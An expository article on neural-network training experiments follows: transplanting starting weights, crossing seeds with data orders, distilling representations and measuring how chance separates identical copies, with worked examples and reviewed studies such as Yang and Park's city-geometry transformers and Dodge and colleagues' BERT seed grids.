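# Setting a neural network's starting weights to test what causes its later behaviour

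## Why experimenters choose a network's starting weights

Experimenters set a neural network's starting weights to find out whether an early difference between two networks causes a later one. They copy weights from one network into another, continue training, and observe what the second network becomes. The same question arises with animals. Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) found in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* that a mouse's early lean towards left or right choices predicts the strategy it settles into weeks later. Nobody can test whether the lean causes the strategy by moving one mouse's half-trained brain into another mouse, but the equivalent transfer is easy with networks.

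### What a training run depends on

A neural network is a function that takes an input, such as an image or a line of text, and computes an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, with simple nonlinear steps in between. The weights are the adjustable numbers that these operations use. They can be written as one long list, and training changes only that list. In *Model Zoos*, Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022) stored tens of thousands of image classifiers as lists of this kind, ranging from fewer than 3,000 numbers to more than 11 million.

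Training works by gradient descent. The training program shows the network a batch of examples and computes the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. For each weight, it then calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. It moves each weight slightly in the direction that should reduce the loss, by an amount that depends on the step size. Adjusting all the weights once is called an update. A run is one complete training, from the first weights to the last, and may contain more than a hundred thousand updates.

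By default, a random number generator draws a network's starting weights. A generator also shuffles the training examples, which sets the data order, the sequence in which the network trains on them. The seed is the number that initializes the generator. Two runs with the same seed get the same starting weights and data order, while two runs with different seeds usually differ in both. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten runs for each of five sizes of language model, with the seed controlling both the starting weights and the data order.

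Using separate random seeds for the starting weights and the data order lets experimenters vary one while holding the other fixed. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a 300-million-parameter language model had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both seeds varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Five runs per figure are too few to rank them reliably, but neither source of randomness appears to have a much smaller effect than the other.

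A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved at one point in a training run. Van der Wal and colleagues released runs with 154 checkpoints each, the first saved before any training and the last after 143,000 updates. A new run can start from any checkpoint, so its starting weights may be fresh random numbers or weights already partly trained in another run.

Many training algorithms keep a record, called the optimiser state, in addition to the network's weights. Adam, a widely used algorithm, keeps running averages of past gradients (the first moment) and of their squares (the second moment), and uses both to calculate the next update. The optimiser state is easy to overlook because it doesn't affect the network's current outputs. In *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, Xu (2026) copied only the first moment from one language-model run into a matched one. This did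 not immediately change the receiving network's weights or outputs, but over the following updates its weights moved further and further from the course they would otherwise have taken.

### A sign of what is coming, or its cause

Runs with the same recipe can behave quite differently. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. They then trained each one further on a new task about angles. Before the new task, the networks' losses were within a 5% band. The new task's training examples never mixed cities from the Americas with cities from elsewhere. On test questions that did mix them, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. A simple linear readout of each network, taken before the new task, partly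 predicted these results. The top tenth of runs by this measure included 7 of the 15 best. Yang and Park call this evidence correlational and follow it with interventions.

A property of a network's weights can predict its later behaviour without causing it. The property may vary with another property of the same weights that is the real cause, or the cause may lie outside the weights. For example, a checkpoint after 1,000 updates depends on the first 1,000 batches. If the run goes through its data only once, the examples in those batches won't appear again, so a difference in the checkpoint goes with a difference in the remaining data. The optimiser state at that checkpoint also depends on those batches. Someone who only observes the run sees all of these factors vary together.

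Drawing new starting weights while holding everything else fixed is already an intervention, and it can show that starting weights affect something. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. All ten had accuracies between 84.4% and 85.9%, but they matched only moderately in which images they represented as similar. In the final layer the study examined, two networks shared on average 44% of the variance in the distances between images.

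Drawing new random starting weights changes every weight at once, in no chosen direction, so it doesn't show which aspect of the draw led to which result. Choosing the weights lets experimenters test a more specific prediction. If the early weights of run A cause A's later behaviour, another run that starts from them should come to behave like A. If it does not, either later training erased the difference or the cause was something that was not copied with the weights. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) examines which parts of final performance come from the initial condition and which parts training erases.

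### The basic experiment

The experimenter starts with two training runs that later behave differently, since otherwise there would be no difference to trace. The experimenter takes weights from one run, the donor, and puts them into the other, the recipient. Both runs need checkpoints from before the behaviour appeared.

The experimenter then performs the transplant by setting some or all of the recipient's weights to the donor's values. Copying the whole network is simple, but copying a part is harder because hidden units (the network's intermediate values) have no fixed order. Swapping two units in a layer, together with all their connections, leaves the output unchanged, so the donor's tenth unit may do the same job as the recipient's fortieth. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) therefore outlines a transplant experiment that starts by aligning the donor's part with the recipient's coordinates.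 The experiment also controls for the recipient's norm, the overall size of its weights, so that the effect of a change in size isn't mistaken for an effect of the donor.

The network then continues training, normally on the same data order as the comparison runs. The experimenter has to decide whether to clear the optimiser state or carry it over. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, compared copies of one language model after different histories of reward, and cleared the state so that those histories could affect later training only through the weights. Truong (2026), in *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, also cleared it, then repeated the experiment with Adam's moments transplanted instead, and the main results held.

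Afterwards the experimenter measures behaviour with the same test that distinguished the donor from the recipient, preferably at intervals rather than once at the end. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* proposes specifying the main outcome before the experiment starts, then tracking whether the donor's trace persists, shifts towards the recipient's own course or disappears.

The result also has to be compared with controls, and means very little otherwise, because any disturbance to a network's weights can change what it goes on to learn. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, took image classifiers from which they had removed most of the weights, set the remaining weights to values from early in training, and then shuffled those values, added noise to them or mixed them with values from other moments. The size of the disturbance alone explained a good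 deal of the difference in accuracy after further training, with larger disturbances tending to leave accuracy lower (a correlation of −0.67 for weights from update 500). But some disturbances of similar size had quite different effects.

Two controls deal with this. In a self-transplant, a network receives its own weights back through the same procedure, which reveals any damage the procedure itself causes. A matched random control changes the weights by the same amount as the transplant, but with random content. Truong built one by treating each network's weights as a vector and rotating the recipient's vector in a random direction by the angle between it and the donor's. If the transplant moves the recipient towards the donor's behaviour and the random rotation does not, the size of the change cannot explain the effect.

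### A notation for outcomes

Let Y be the later behaviour, expressed as a number: accuracy on some test, say, or the number of updates that a network needs to learn a task. With the architecture, the set of training examples and the step-size rule all fixed, the outcome of a run is

Y(w, d, s),

where w stands for the starting weights, d for the data order and s for the optimiser state at the start. If the step size follows a schedule, s includes the position in that schedule. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used a close relative of this notation, a function that takes the weights at one step and the randomness of training and returns the weights at a later step. Their randomness covers random alterations of the training images as well as their order. In the same way, d can stand for any chance events during a run,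 including the answers that a language model samples when it learns from rewards. Equal arguments do not quite guarantee equal outcomes, because some computations on graphics processors do not repeat to the last digit.

With subscripts for runs A and B, and 0 for an empty optimiser state, the common comparisons look like this:

| Comparison | Outcomes | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs with different seeds | Y(w_A, d_A, 0) and Y(w_B, d_B, 0) | w and d |
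| Different starting weights on one data order | Y(w_A, d_B, 0) and Y(w_B, d_B, 0) | w |
| Two copies of one network on different data orders | Y(w_A, d_A, 0) and Y(w_A, d_B, 0) | d |
| Transplant of the optimiser state alone | Y(w_B, d_B, s_A) and Y(w_B, d_B, s_B) | s |

The effect of one argument may depend on the value of another, which is called an interaction. Suppose starting weights w_A give a better outcome than w_B on data order d_A but a worse one on d_B. Then the effect of the starting weights has no single value, and an experiment on only one data order would not show the reversal.

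### Where the chosen values come from

The experimenter can copy a whole set of weights from another run. Training produced these weights, so the experiment tests differences that arise on their own. But the copy includes everything in the checkpoint, so the experimenter can't tell from a positive result which part mattered.

Copying only some of a network's weights helps narrow down where a difference comes from. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) trains a small model first, then uses its embedding (the table that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers) as the starting point for the embedding of a larger model, which may even have a different architecture. The aim was faster learning, but the same method can test whether a difference comes from the embedding. However, the copied part is joined to layers it never trained with, so a failure may mean only that the parts fit together badly.

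Editing alters one property of the network's own starting weights. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number. They split the random starting embedding into waves of different frequencies, made the waves at one frequency larger or smaller, put the embedding back together and trained from there.

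In the same study, Ding and colleagues also built starting weights by hand, constructing an embedding in which two frequencies stood in a chosen ratio and all the others were close to zero. This method gives the most control over what the network starts with, but no ordinary random draw would produce such an embedding. The experiment therefore shows what effect a property can have, but not how large that effect is in normal runs.

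Some designs fit more than one of these categories. For example, Truong combined the overall size of one run's weights with the direction of another's, which is partly copying and partly editing.

### Equal behaviour, different learning

Two networks that behave alike at the start can still learn differently if their weights differ, as an example with only two weights shows. Let the output be y = w2·w1·x, with input x = 1, target 1 and step size 0.1. One network starts with (w1, w2) = (1, 0.1) and the other with (0.316, 0.316). Both output 0.1, and they agree on every other input too, because the output depends only on the input and the product of the weights.

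Take half the squared error, ½(1 − y)², as the loss. Its gradient is −(1 − y)·w2 for the weight w1 and −(1 − y)·w1 for the weight w2, so the push on each weight is proportional to the other weight. The error is 0.9 in both networks, and with a step size of 0.1 each weight grows by 0.09 times its partner:

- From (1, 0.1), the weights become 1 + 0.009 = 1.009 and 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19, and the output is about 0.192.
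- From (0.316, 0.316), both weights become about 0.345, and the output is about 0.119.

The unbalanced network's output has changed almost five times as much. The change is close to the step size times the error times (w1² + w2²), and that sum is 1.01 for the unbalanced network and 0.2 for the balanced one. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, derive the same sum as the learning speed in their minimal model when both layers have the same step size. The unbalanced network stays ahead, reaching an output of 0.44 after four updates, while the balanced one needs ten.

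The two networks also end up with different weights. Kunin and colleagues show that when the training steps are very small, the difference w1² − w2² stays constant. The balanced network therefore arrives at (1, 1) and the other at roughly (1.27, 0.79). Both then output 1, but the initial imbalance is still present when any later training begins.

Larger networks have far more of this freedom. In a linear network with two layers of weights, W1 and then W2, an experimenter can multiply W1 by any invertible matrix Q and W2 by the inverse of Q without changing any output (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025, *Not all solutions are created equal*). Two networks with the same outputs can therefore still have different w.

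Before comparing how fast the copies learned, Schulz divided each hidden unit's incoming weights by their norm and multiplied its outgoing weights by the same amount. This preserved every output and removed one difference of scale that could have altered learning speed. The copies still learned at different speeds, and on two of the four new targets, the copies that learned faster had performed worse at the start.

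## Runs that differ only in their random seed

Repeating a run with a new seed is the easiest way to get two networks with similar behaviour and different weights. Van der Wal and colleagues compared fifty language-model runs, and most ended with about the same accuracy as the other runs of their size. The only two that stood out were 410-million-parameter models whose training loss had jumped suddenly. Individual answers varied more. By the end of training, a new run's multiple-choice answers agreed with the original run's at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical choices.

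Summary statistics of the weights distinguished the two outliers well before their accuracy fell. They were of little use for forecasting, though, because predicting a run's final accuracy required statistics from at least 120,000 of its 143,000 updates. The seed set both the starting weights and the data order, so these runs can't show which of the two caused the drop in accuracy, or whether both were needed.

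### Crossing starting weights with data orders

A crossed design separates the two. The experimenter draws several sets of starting weights and several data orders, then trains every set of weights on every order. Ten of each make a grid of 100 runs, in which the runs in a row share their starting weights and the runs in a column share their data order. The score in row i and column j is then a sum of four parts:

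Y_ij = m + a_i + b_j + c_ij

Here m is the average over the whole grid. The main effect of starting weights i, written a_i, is that row's average minus m, and the main effect of data order j, written b_j, is that column's average minus m. The interaction, c_ij, is whatever remains.

An example with two sets of weights and two orders shows how much the interaction can hide:

| | Data order 1 | Data order 2 | Average |
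|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Starting weights 2 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Every row and column averages 0.30, so all the main effects are zero. Each score is 0.30 plus or minus an interaction of 0.15, so the differences between scores come entirely from how the weights and data order combine. An experimenter who used only data order 1 would find the first set of weights better by 0.30, and one who used only order 2 would find it worse by 0.30. If the scores were 0.45, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.15 instead, there would be no interaction, because the first set of weights would score 0.15 higher than the second on either order.

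Many studies don't fill in a grid but vary one source of randomness at a time and compare the spread of scores. Let V_w, V_d and V_wd be the variances (squared standard deviations) that come from the starting weights, the data order and their interaction. On average, the spread is then:

- V_w + V_d + V_wd when both vary
- V_w + V_wd when only the starting weights vary
- V_d + V_wd when only the data order varies

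In the example all three equal 0.15², or 0.0225, because V_wd is the only term above zero. Varying one source at a time would correctly suggest that starting weights and data order matter equally, but it wouldn't show that neither has any effect on average. One sign of this is that the two single-source variances add up to more than the total, and the excess is V_wd. Another is the correlation between runs. If two runs share starting weights but not data order, the expected correlation between their scores is V_w divided by the total variance, which is zero here.

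If the same weights and the same order can give different scores, a grid with one run per cell can't separate the noise from the interaction. Repeating each cell solves this, because the spread within cells measures only the noise. Subtracting the noise's share from the variation that the main effects don't explain gives the interaction. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses this method on a related problem, crossing training seeds with test maps in a grid-world game and testing the same weights on the same map several times. The repeated tests can distinguish a network that is better on certain maps from one that was lucky in a single test.

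### Pretraining as a lottery

Yang and Park made a crossing of this kind with the small transformers described earlier. After fine-tuning, those networks' accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50 on questions that mixed cities from the Americas with cities from elsewhere. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on a new task, done after pretraining, the long first stage on general data. Here the pretraining text came from seven geometric tasks, such as giving the distance between two cities. It named each city by an arbitrary string and never gave its coordinates, so a network could learn where the cities lay only from the relations between them.

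An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle. Chance accuracy is 0.06, and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10. As a stricter baseline, Yang and Park pretrained networks on text that never related the two groups of cities, which reached an accuracy of at most 0.20 after fine-tuning. They therefore counted only scores above 0.205 as generalisation. Of the 278 runs, 216 scored 0.205 or lower and only 15 reached 0.30.

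Pretraining loss explains little of this variation. It correlated with generalisation at −0.41, but only 2 of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised best. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the checkpoint where each first reached a shared loss value, and accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. These scores correlated at 0.84 with the scores from the final checkpoints, so the ranking was largely settled by the time the runs reached that loss.

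The fine-tuning seed mattered less than the choice of pretrained network, which accounted for 74% of the variance when Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen networks with ten seeds each. Each run started from an exact copy of a pretrained network, so most of the difference came from the weights at the end of pretraining.

Starting weights alone do not explain why some runs score higher than others. Yang and Park took ten runs from across the range of scores and trained each run's starting weights on the other nine runs' data orders, for ninety more pretraining runs. If good starting weights were enough, the weights from high-scoring runs should also have done well on other orders, but a run's original score correlated at only −0.12 with the average score of its starting weights on the other nine orders. The same correlation for data orders paired with other starting weights was 0.02.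 The best original run's starting weights averaged 0.15 on the other orders, and its data order averaged 0.18 with the other weights. The best new combination scored 0.36, although the two runs it came from had scored 0.30 and 0.25.

The ninety new runs look much like a new random sample. Sixteen per cent passed the 0.205 line, against 22% of the original 278, and 2% reached 0.30, against 5%. Yang and Park read the grid as evidence of an interaction, which would produce this pattern. But noise in pretraining would produce it too, and with only one run per cell, the grid can't distinguish the two. The correlations are also imprecise. With ten points, an observed −0.12 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.70 to 0.55.

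### Copying a representation instead of weights

A network's representation of an input is the list of internal values it computes for that input at some layer. Mehrer and colleagues' image classifiers had similar accuracy but only moderately similar representations. Yang and Park suspected that such differences in representation determine how well a network generalises after fine-tuning. They focused on the 128 values their networks compute after the fifth of six layers.

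They first supplied the correct geometry themselves. A learned linear map turned each city's true coordinates into 128 numbers, which they added to the network's internal values wherever the city appeared, in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position, accuracy stayed at 0.17. The gain therefore came from the geometry rather than from having a fixed label for each city.

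These runs used a separate implementation with somewhat different tasks and settings, so only the comparison between the three conditions is meaningful. Removing the coordinates at test time brought accuracy down to chance or below, which means the networks were using the supplied coordinates rather than a map of their own. The experiment shows that a correct map is sufficient for good generalisation, but not that ordinary runs differ because of their maps.

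The next experiment addressed that with distillation, a method in which one network, the teacher, provides targets for training another. The teacher was one of the three best runs and the recipients were two poor ones. The recipient first trained on ordinary pretraining text with the loss

‖h(x; w) − h(x; w_T)‖²,

where h is the list of layer-five values for text x, w is the recipient's changing weights and w_T is the teacher's fixed weights. The recipient then went through fine-tuning with this loss still switched on. Its accuracy on the mixed questions rose from below 0.10 to 0.28 in one case and 0.27 in the other. Distilling a recipient towards its own pretrained representation produced no generalisation, and in the one recipient that received extra pretraining instead, accuracy was only 0.10.

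As a further control, Yang and Park distilled the teacher's behaviour by training the recipients to match its predicted probabilities for the next piece of text. The recipients' predictions moved closer to the teacher's, but accuracy on the mixed questions stayed at 0.07. The networks already agreed on 81% of top predictions before distillation, so little was left to copy. The differences that affected fine-tuning hardly appeared in the pretraining outputs.

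Networks whose pretraining text had kept the two groups of cities apart stayed at about 0.11 even after further training on statements that related the groups. But distilling the representation of a teacher with mixed pretraining into one such network raised it to 0.32.

Copying a representation transfers less of the teacher than copying its weights. Many settings of the weights give the same layer-five values, just as many can give the same outputs. Distillation uses gradient descent to find one such setting near the recipient's own weights. It does not copy the teacher's other properties, such as the balance between its layers or the contents of its sixth layer. A weight transplant would copy all of them, including any that are unrelated to the effect.

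Distillation is also a form of training, and here it continued during the test. When Yang and Park switched off the distillation loss before fine-tuning, one recipient reached 0.20 and fell back to 0.13, and the other stayed at 0.10. The full effect therefore requires distillation to continue during fine-tuning, whereas a transplant changes only the starting weights.

Teachers also pass recipients something slightly different from what caused the variation among the 278 runs. Yang and Park had also fine-tuned every run with a penalty on changes to its layer-five values. When they separately distilled 274 teachers into the same recipient, the recipient's accuracy correlated at 0.70 with the teacher's score under that penalty. In a smaller series with 29 teachers, the correlation with the teacher's score under ordinary fine-tuning was −0.21. Their explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning also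 changes the representation, so its results don't depend only on the representation that pretraining produced.

These experiments are good evidence that the representation is a mediator, meaning that an earlier cause produces a later effect through it. They don't show whether the starting weights produce the representation, and the ten-by-ten grid suggests that the starting weights alone would not explain it.

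Yang and Park repeated the distillation with Pythia, the family of language models that van der Wal and colleagues extended. The training text listed the city where each invented person lived and the invented country each city was in. The networks were then tested on naming the country of people about whom they had never seen that question. In the worst of the ten 160-million-parameter runs, accuracy was 0.22 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.26 after distillation from the run's own layer-ten representation (the self-distillation control), and 0.40 after distillation from a strong run's layer-ten representation. Using the strong run's layer-two representation gave no improvement over the self-distillation control.

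At 410 million parameters, distillation from deep layers beat the same control in 22 of 24 settings. One of the two teachers scored only 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning, yet its recipients scored between 0.47 and 0.54 at those layers. A recipient that scores well above its teacher has gained something from the teacher's representation and hasn't just copied the teacher's behaviour.

### Starting weights that did well on several tasks

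Yang and Park modelled their grid on the one in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020). Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, on four tasks. They ran every combination of 25 sets of starting weights and 25 data orders for three of the tasks, and of 15 each for the fourth, which made 2,100 runs. Only the 2,048 weights in the new final layer started from random values. The rest of BERT's 340 million weights came from the same pretrained copy in every run.

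The standard deviations of the scores show how little changed when Dodge and colleagues fixed either source:

| Task | Both vary | Only data order varies | Only starting weights vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.061 | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| Entailment | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.067 |
| Grammaticality | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| Sentiment | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 0.0024 |

Dodge and colleagues concluded that starting weights and data order contribute comparably. Squaring the figures gives a rough split of the variance. Fixing the starting weights removes about a tenth of it for paraphrase and entailment, a fifth for grammaticality and almost none for sentiment. Fixing the data order removes between 6% and 12% for the first three tasks and about a quarter for sentiment. Neither source alone explains the remaining variance, roughly 70% to 85%. It could be interaction between the two or noise, because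 each combination of starting weights and data order was run only once.

Even so, some starting weights did well across tasks. The final layer has the same shape in all four tasks, so Dodge and colleagues could start it from the same random values in each. Seed 12 came first on grammaticality and entailment, second on paraphrase and third on sentiment. If the rankings on the four tasks were unrelated, the chance of at least one seed finishing in the top three every time would be about 1 in 200. That is fair evidence of a main effect of the starting weights, although they noticed the pattern after the fact.

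Their significance tests are weaker evidence. Dodge and colleagues compared the best and worst seeds for starting weights, and likewise for data order, and found a significant difference on every task. But they chose each pair after seeing the scores, and the best and worst of 25 equally good seeds would typically give a p-value just under 0.01. Only three of their eight p-values are far below that. Two are for starting weights, on the paraphrase and entailment tasks, and one is for data order, on the sentiment task.

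On the three smaller tasks, some runs failed, doing little better than always giving the most common answer. For paraphrase and entailment, failures were more common with the worst starting weights and the worst data orders. A main effect in this grid may therefore come partly from a change in the risk of failure, rather than a change in how successful networks generalise.

### Varying one source at a time

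Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, used a measure closer to Yang and Park's. They trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting. The test strings had equal numbers of each bracket but were improperly nested, so the results showed which rule a network followed.

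Li and colleagues trained 270 networks, using five sets of starting weights and three data orders for each of 18 combinations of settings. All of them classified at least 99% of ordinary validation strings correctly. On the test strings, changing only the starting weights or only the data order often changed accuracy by 10 percentage points or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90. The ranges in accuracy had similar distributions for the two sources, which Li and colleagues called equally influential. This suggests that V_w and V_d are about equal. It does not show how large V_wd is, and the 2×2 example would have produced the same finding.

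Image generation adds a third source of randomness. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained networks that learn to turn noise into pictures, and the training program mixes fresh noise into the images at every update. They scored each network by its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a large set of generated images departs statistically from real ones. The average was 34.7, and lower is better. The standard deviation between training runs depended on what varied:

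| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of FID |
|---|---|
| Starting weights, data order and training noise | 0.438 |
| Training noise only | 0.336 |
| Starting weights only | 0.294 |
| Data order only | 0.221 |
| None of them (same seeds) | 0.047 |

The three single-source variances add up to 0.25, while the variance when everything varies is 0.19. Dufour and colleagues describe the sources as overlapping, and interactions would produce such an excess. However, the excess is not much larger than the statistical error in the 0.19 figure, since that figure is based on 25 runs.

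Their last row is relevant to the problem of having only one run per cell. Repeated runs with identical seeds differed only because of rounding in the parallel hardware. Their final weights still differed by 5% to 6%, but their scores hardly changed. If the same held for Yang and Park's networks, most of the unexplained variation in their grid would be interaction. But small changes in the weights may matter much more for the questions that mixed the two groups of cities, because those questions tested something that fine-tuning had left open, whereas FID summarises 50,000 images at once.

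The language-model losses quoted earlier from *Pre-training under infinite compute* show a larger excess. The variance when only the starting weights vary plus the variance when only the data order varies is 1.6 times the variance when both vary. Taken literally, this would mean that more than 60% of the variance is interaction or noise, but five runs per figure are far too few to rely on that number.

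### The Pythia runs with separate seeds

The public Pythia language models appear to allow the same comparison. According to *pythia 160m seed1*, EleutherAI's page for one of the models, the 160-million-parameter size has three extra runs that vary only the data order and three that vary only the starting weights. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) used both sets in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*. They measured how far each training example moved a network towards its final weights, and tracked which subjects contributed most at each stage. The pattern was highly consistent across the runs labelled as varying the starting weights, and somewhat less consistent across those with different data orders. They concluded that data order may have the larger effect.

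*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compares the earliest checkpoints and reports that the three runs labelled as varying the starting weights actually have the same starting weights and data order as the original model. Nishida and colleagues were therefore comparing runs that had new data orders with near-repeats of one run. The near-repeats would be expected to be more consistent, so the result can't show whether starting weights or data order causes more variation.

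The mislabelled runs are still informative, because they did not reproduce the original run despite having the same starting weights and data order. Between the first and second updates, the direction in which their weights moved had a cosine similarity of only 0.67 with the original's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The paper discusses this under the heading of Adam's history, which suggests that the optimiser state caused the difference. By the end of training, these runs were about as far from the original as the runs with different data orders. The same check confirmed that the runs meant to vary both sources do have different starting weights. Yang and Park's replication used those runs, so the mislabelling doesn't affect it.

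### Failed runs in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards for its actions, and repeated runs often differ widely. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) studied simulated robots that a network controls from camera images. On a walking task, most runs learned well, while a few made no progress early on and never recovered.

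To test whether bad starting weights caused poor runs, Bjorck and colleagues made ten pairs of runs for each of five tasks. The two runs in a pair shared their starting weights and a first batch of experience from random actions, but all later randomness was independent. The correlation between paired scores was close to zero, so starting weights had no sizeable average effect. The correlation estimates only this average effect, so some starting weights might still have failed in combination with particular later events. Testing each set of starting weights with each sequence of later events would be hard here, because a network's own actions produce its training data.

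They also started new runs with only the image-processing layers copied from an above-average run, using that run's weights from halfway through training. If poor image features had caused some runs to fail, this should have prevented those failures. But averaged over the five tasks, the standard deviation of the scores barely changed, from 181 to 174, and the mean fell from 405 to 364. On the walking task, the spread increased.

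The failures came instead from very large values entering the function that squeezes the network's chosen actions into the range from −1 to 1. Such values push the result to one end of the range, where the gradient nearly vanishes and learning stalls. Almost every run began in this state, whatever its starting weights. Most escaped, and chance later in training determined which ones did. Rescaling the features before the final layer to a fixed length prevented the problem and, together with other changes, cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks by more than a factor of three.

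### How far the results disagree

Dodge et al. and Li et al. found that starting weights and data order contribute about equally, while Yang and Park found that neither alone predicts the result. Both findings would be true if the two interacted strongly. Dodge et al. and Yang and Park do conflict over main effects, since Dodge et al.'s seed 12 did well almost everywhere, while Yang and Park's best starting weights did poorly on other data orders.

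Even this conflict may be small, because Yang and Park's grid can't rule out a main effect of starting weights as large as the one in the older study. If starting weights accounted for a tenth of the variance in the grid, as they did on the paraphrase task, a run's original score would be expected to correlate at only about 0.2 with the average for its starting weights on other orders. Ten runs are too few to distinguish that correlation from zero.

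The experiments also differ in ways that could produce a genuine disagreement. Dodge and colleagues randomised a single layer on top of a network that was otherwise the same in every run, then made only three passes through the training data, so that layer's starting values had little time to lose their influence. Yang and Park randomised the whole network and trained it for 656,000 updates, which gave the data order far more opportunity to change the course of training. They also measured different outcomes. Avoiding failure on a familiar kind of test may depend on a few properties of the starting weights that help with any data order, whereas generalising to combinations that the training data left open may depend on which of several equally good solutions a run happens to reach.

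The choice of data order can decide the result of a transplant. If starting weights and data order interact strongly, a donor's starting weights may reproduce its behaviour only with the donor's own data order, so an experiment needs several orders. A later checkpoint differs as a donor because its weights already contain the combined effect of the starting weights and the data seen so far.

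## Identical copies given one difference

If two training runs start from identical weights, any later difference between them must come from how the experimenter treated them or from chance during training. An experimenter can also give two copies known histories by training them differently in one respect, then compare how they learn something new. The main obstacle is that chance can make two copies differ almost as much as two unrelated runs.

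### How far chance separates two copies

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained pairs of image classifiers from the same seed on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one network of each pair, Jordan multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001. After 128 passes through the training data, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. In short training runs, changing one weight had less effect than changing the seed, with 7.0% to 7.5% disagreement compared with about 8.5%.

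Jordan also gave separate seeds to the starting weights, the data order and the random alterations of the training images. Across 4,000 runs of 64 passes, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.160 percentage points when all three seeds varied and 0.158 when only the starting weights varied. Varying only the data order or only the image alterations produced about as much variation. With all three seeds fixed, training repeated exactly, so none of this variation came from other randomness. As in the earlier two-by-two example, nearly all the variance therefore comes from how the sources combine. This was not yet true after four passes, when the standard deviation was 0.38 points with only the starting weights varied and 0.45 with all three seeds varied.

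These differences hardly affect the networks' overall accuracy. Jordan trained 60,000 networks for 64 passes and found that their errors on different images were almost independent. One image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If the two results were unrelated, 21.97% of the networks should have got both right, and 21.83% did. Independent errors alone would give test accuracy a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the observed standard deviation was 0.149. Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would vary by only 0.033 points.

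Chance affects results more when the test differs from the training data. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the same estimate was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Yang and Park's mixed questions about cities were also unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, so large differences between their runs are less surprising.

Almost any manipulation disturbs a network more than changing one weight by a tenth of a per cent. A difference between two copies is therefore not enough, on its own, to show that the manipulation mattered. The experimenter needs several pairs, most of which differ in the same direction.

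### When a disturbance matters most

Jordan found that the two networks disagreed less when the single weight was changed later in training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) examined the timing more closely in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained an image classifier up to a chosen moment, copied it, added a small disturbance to one copy and trained both on identical batches. They then measured how far the loss rose along a straight line between the two final sets of weights. A large rise, or high barrier, means the two copies have settled into separate low-loss regions.

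At the start of training, changing one weight was enough to create a barrier. The same disturbances had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only a very large disturbance, a tenth of the size of the random starting weights, produced a barrier. Reordering the hidden units of one copy to match the other did not lower the barriers, so the copies had probably learned different functions.

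Pretrained networks were far more stable, but more pretraining did not always increase stability. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining updates. On two of five language tasks, the last checkpoint was the least stable, with the highest barriers between copies. Longer pretraining could also reduce stability in OLMo, a larger language model, when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems.

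Copies can also diverge while their loss stays nearly the same. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a 77-million-parameter language model for 5,000 updates and disturbed copies of it at different checkpoints. A disturbance of nominal size 0.00001 at update 2,000 changed the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) in 35.7% of cases after 200 further updates. It also changed 16.2% of answers on multiple-choice benchmarks, while the validation loss hardly moved. After 1,000 further updates, copies disturbed at update 2,000 disagreed on about 27% of tokens, compared with no more than 1.5% for copies disturbed at update 4,000.

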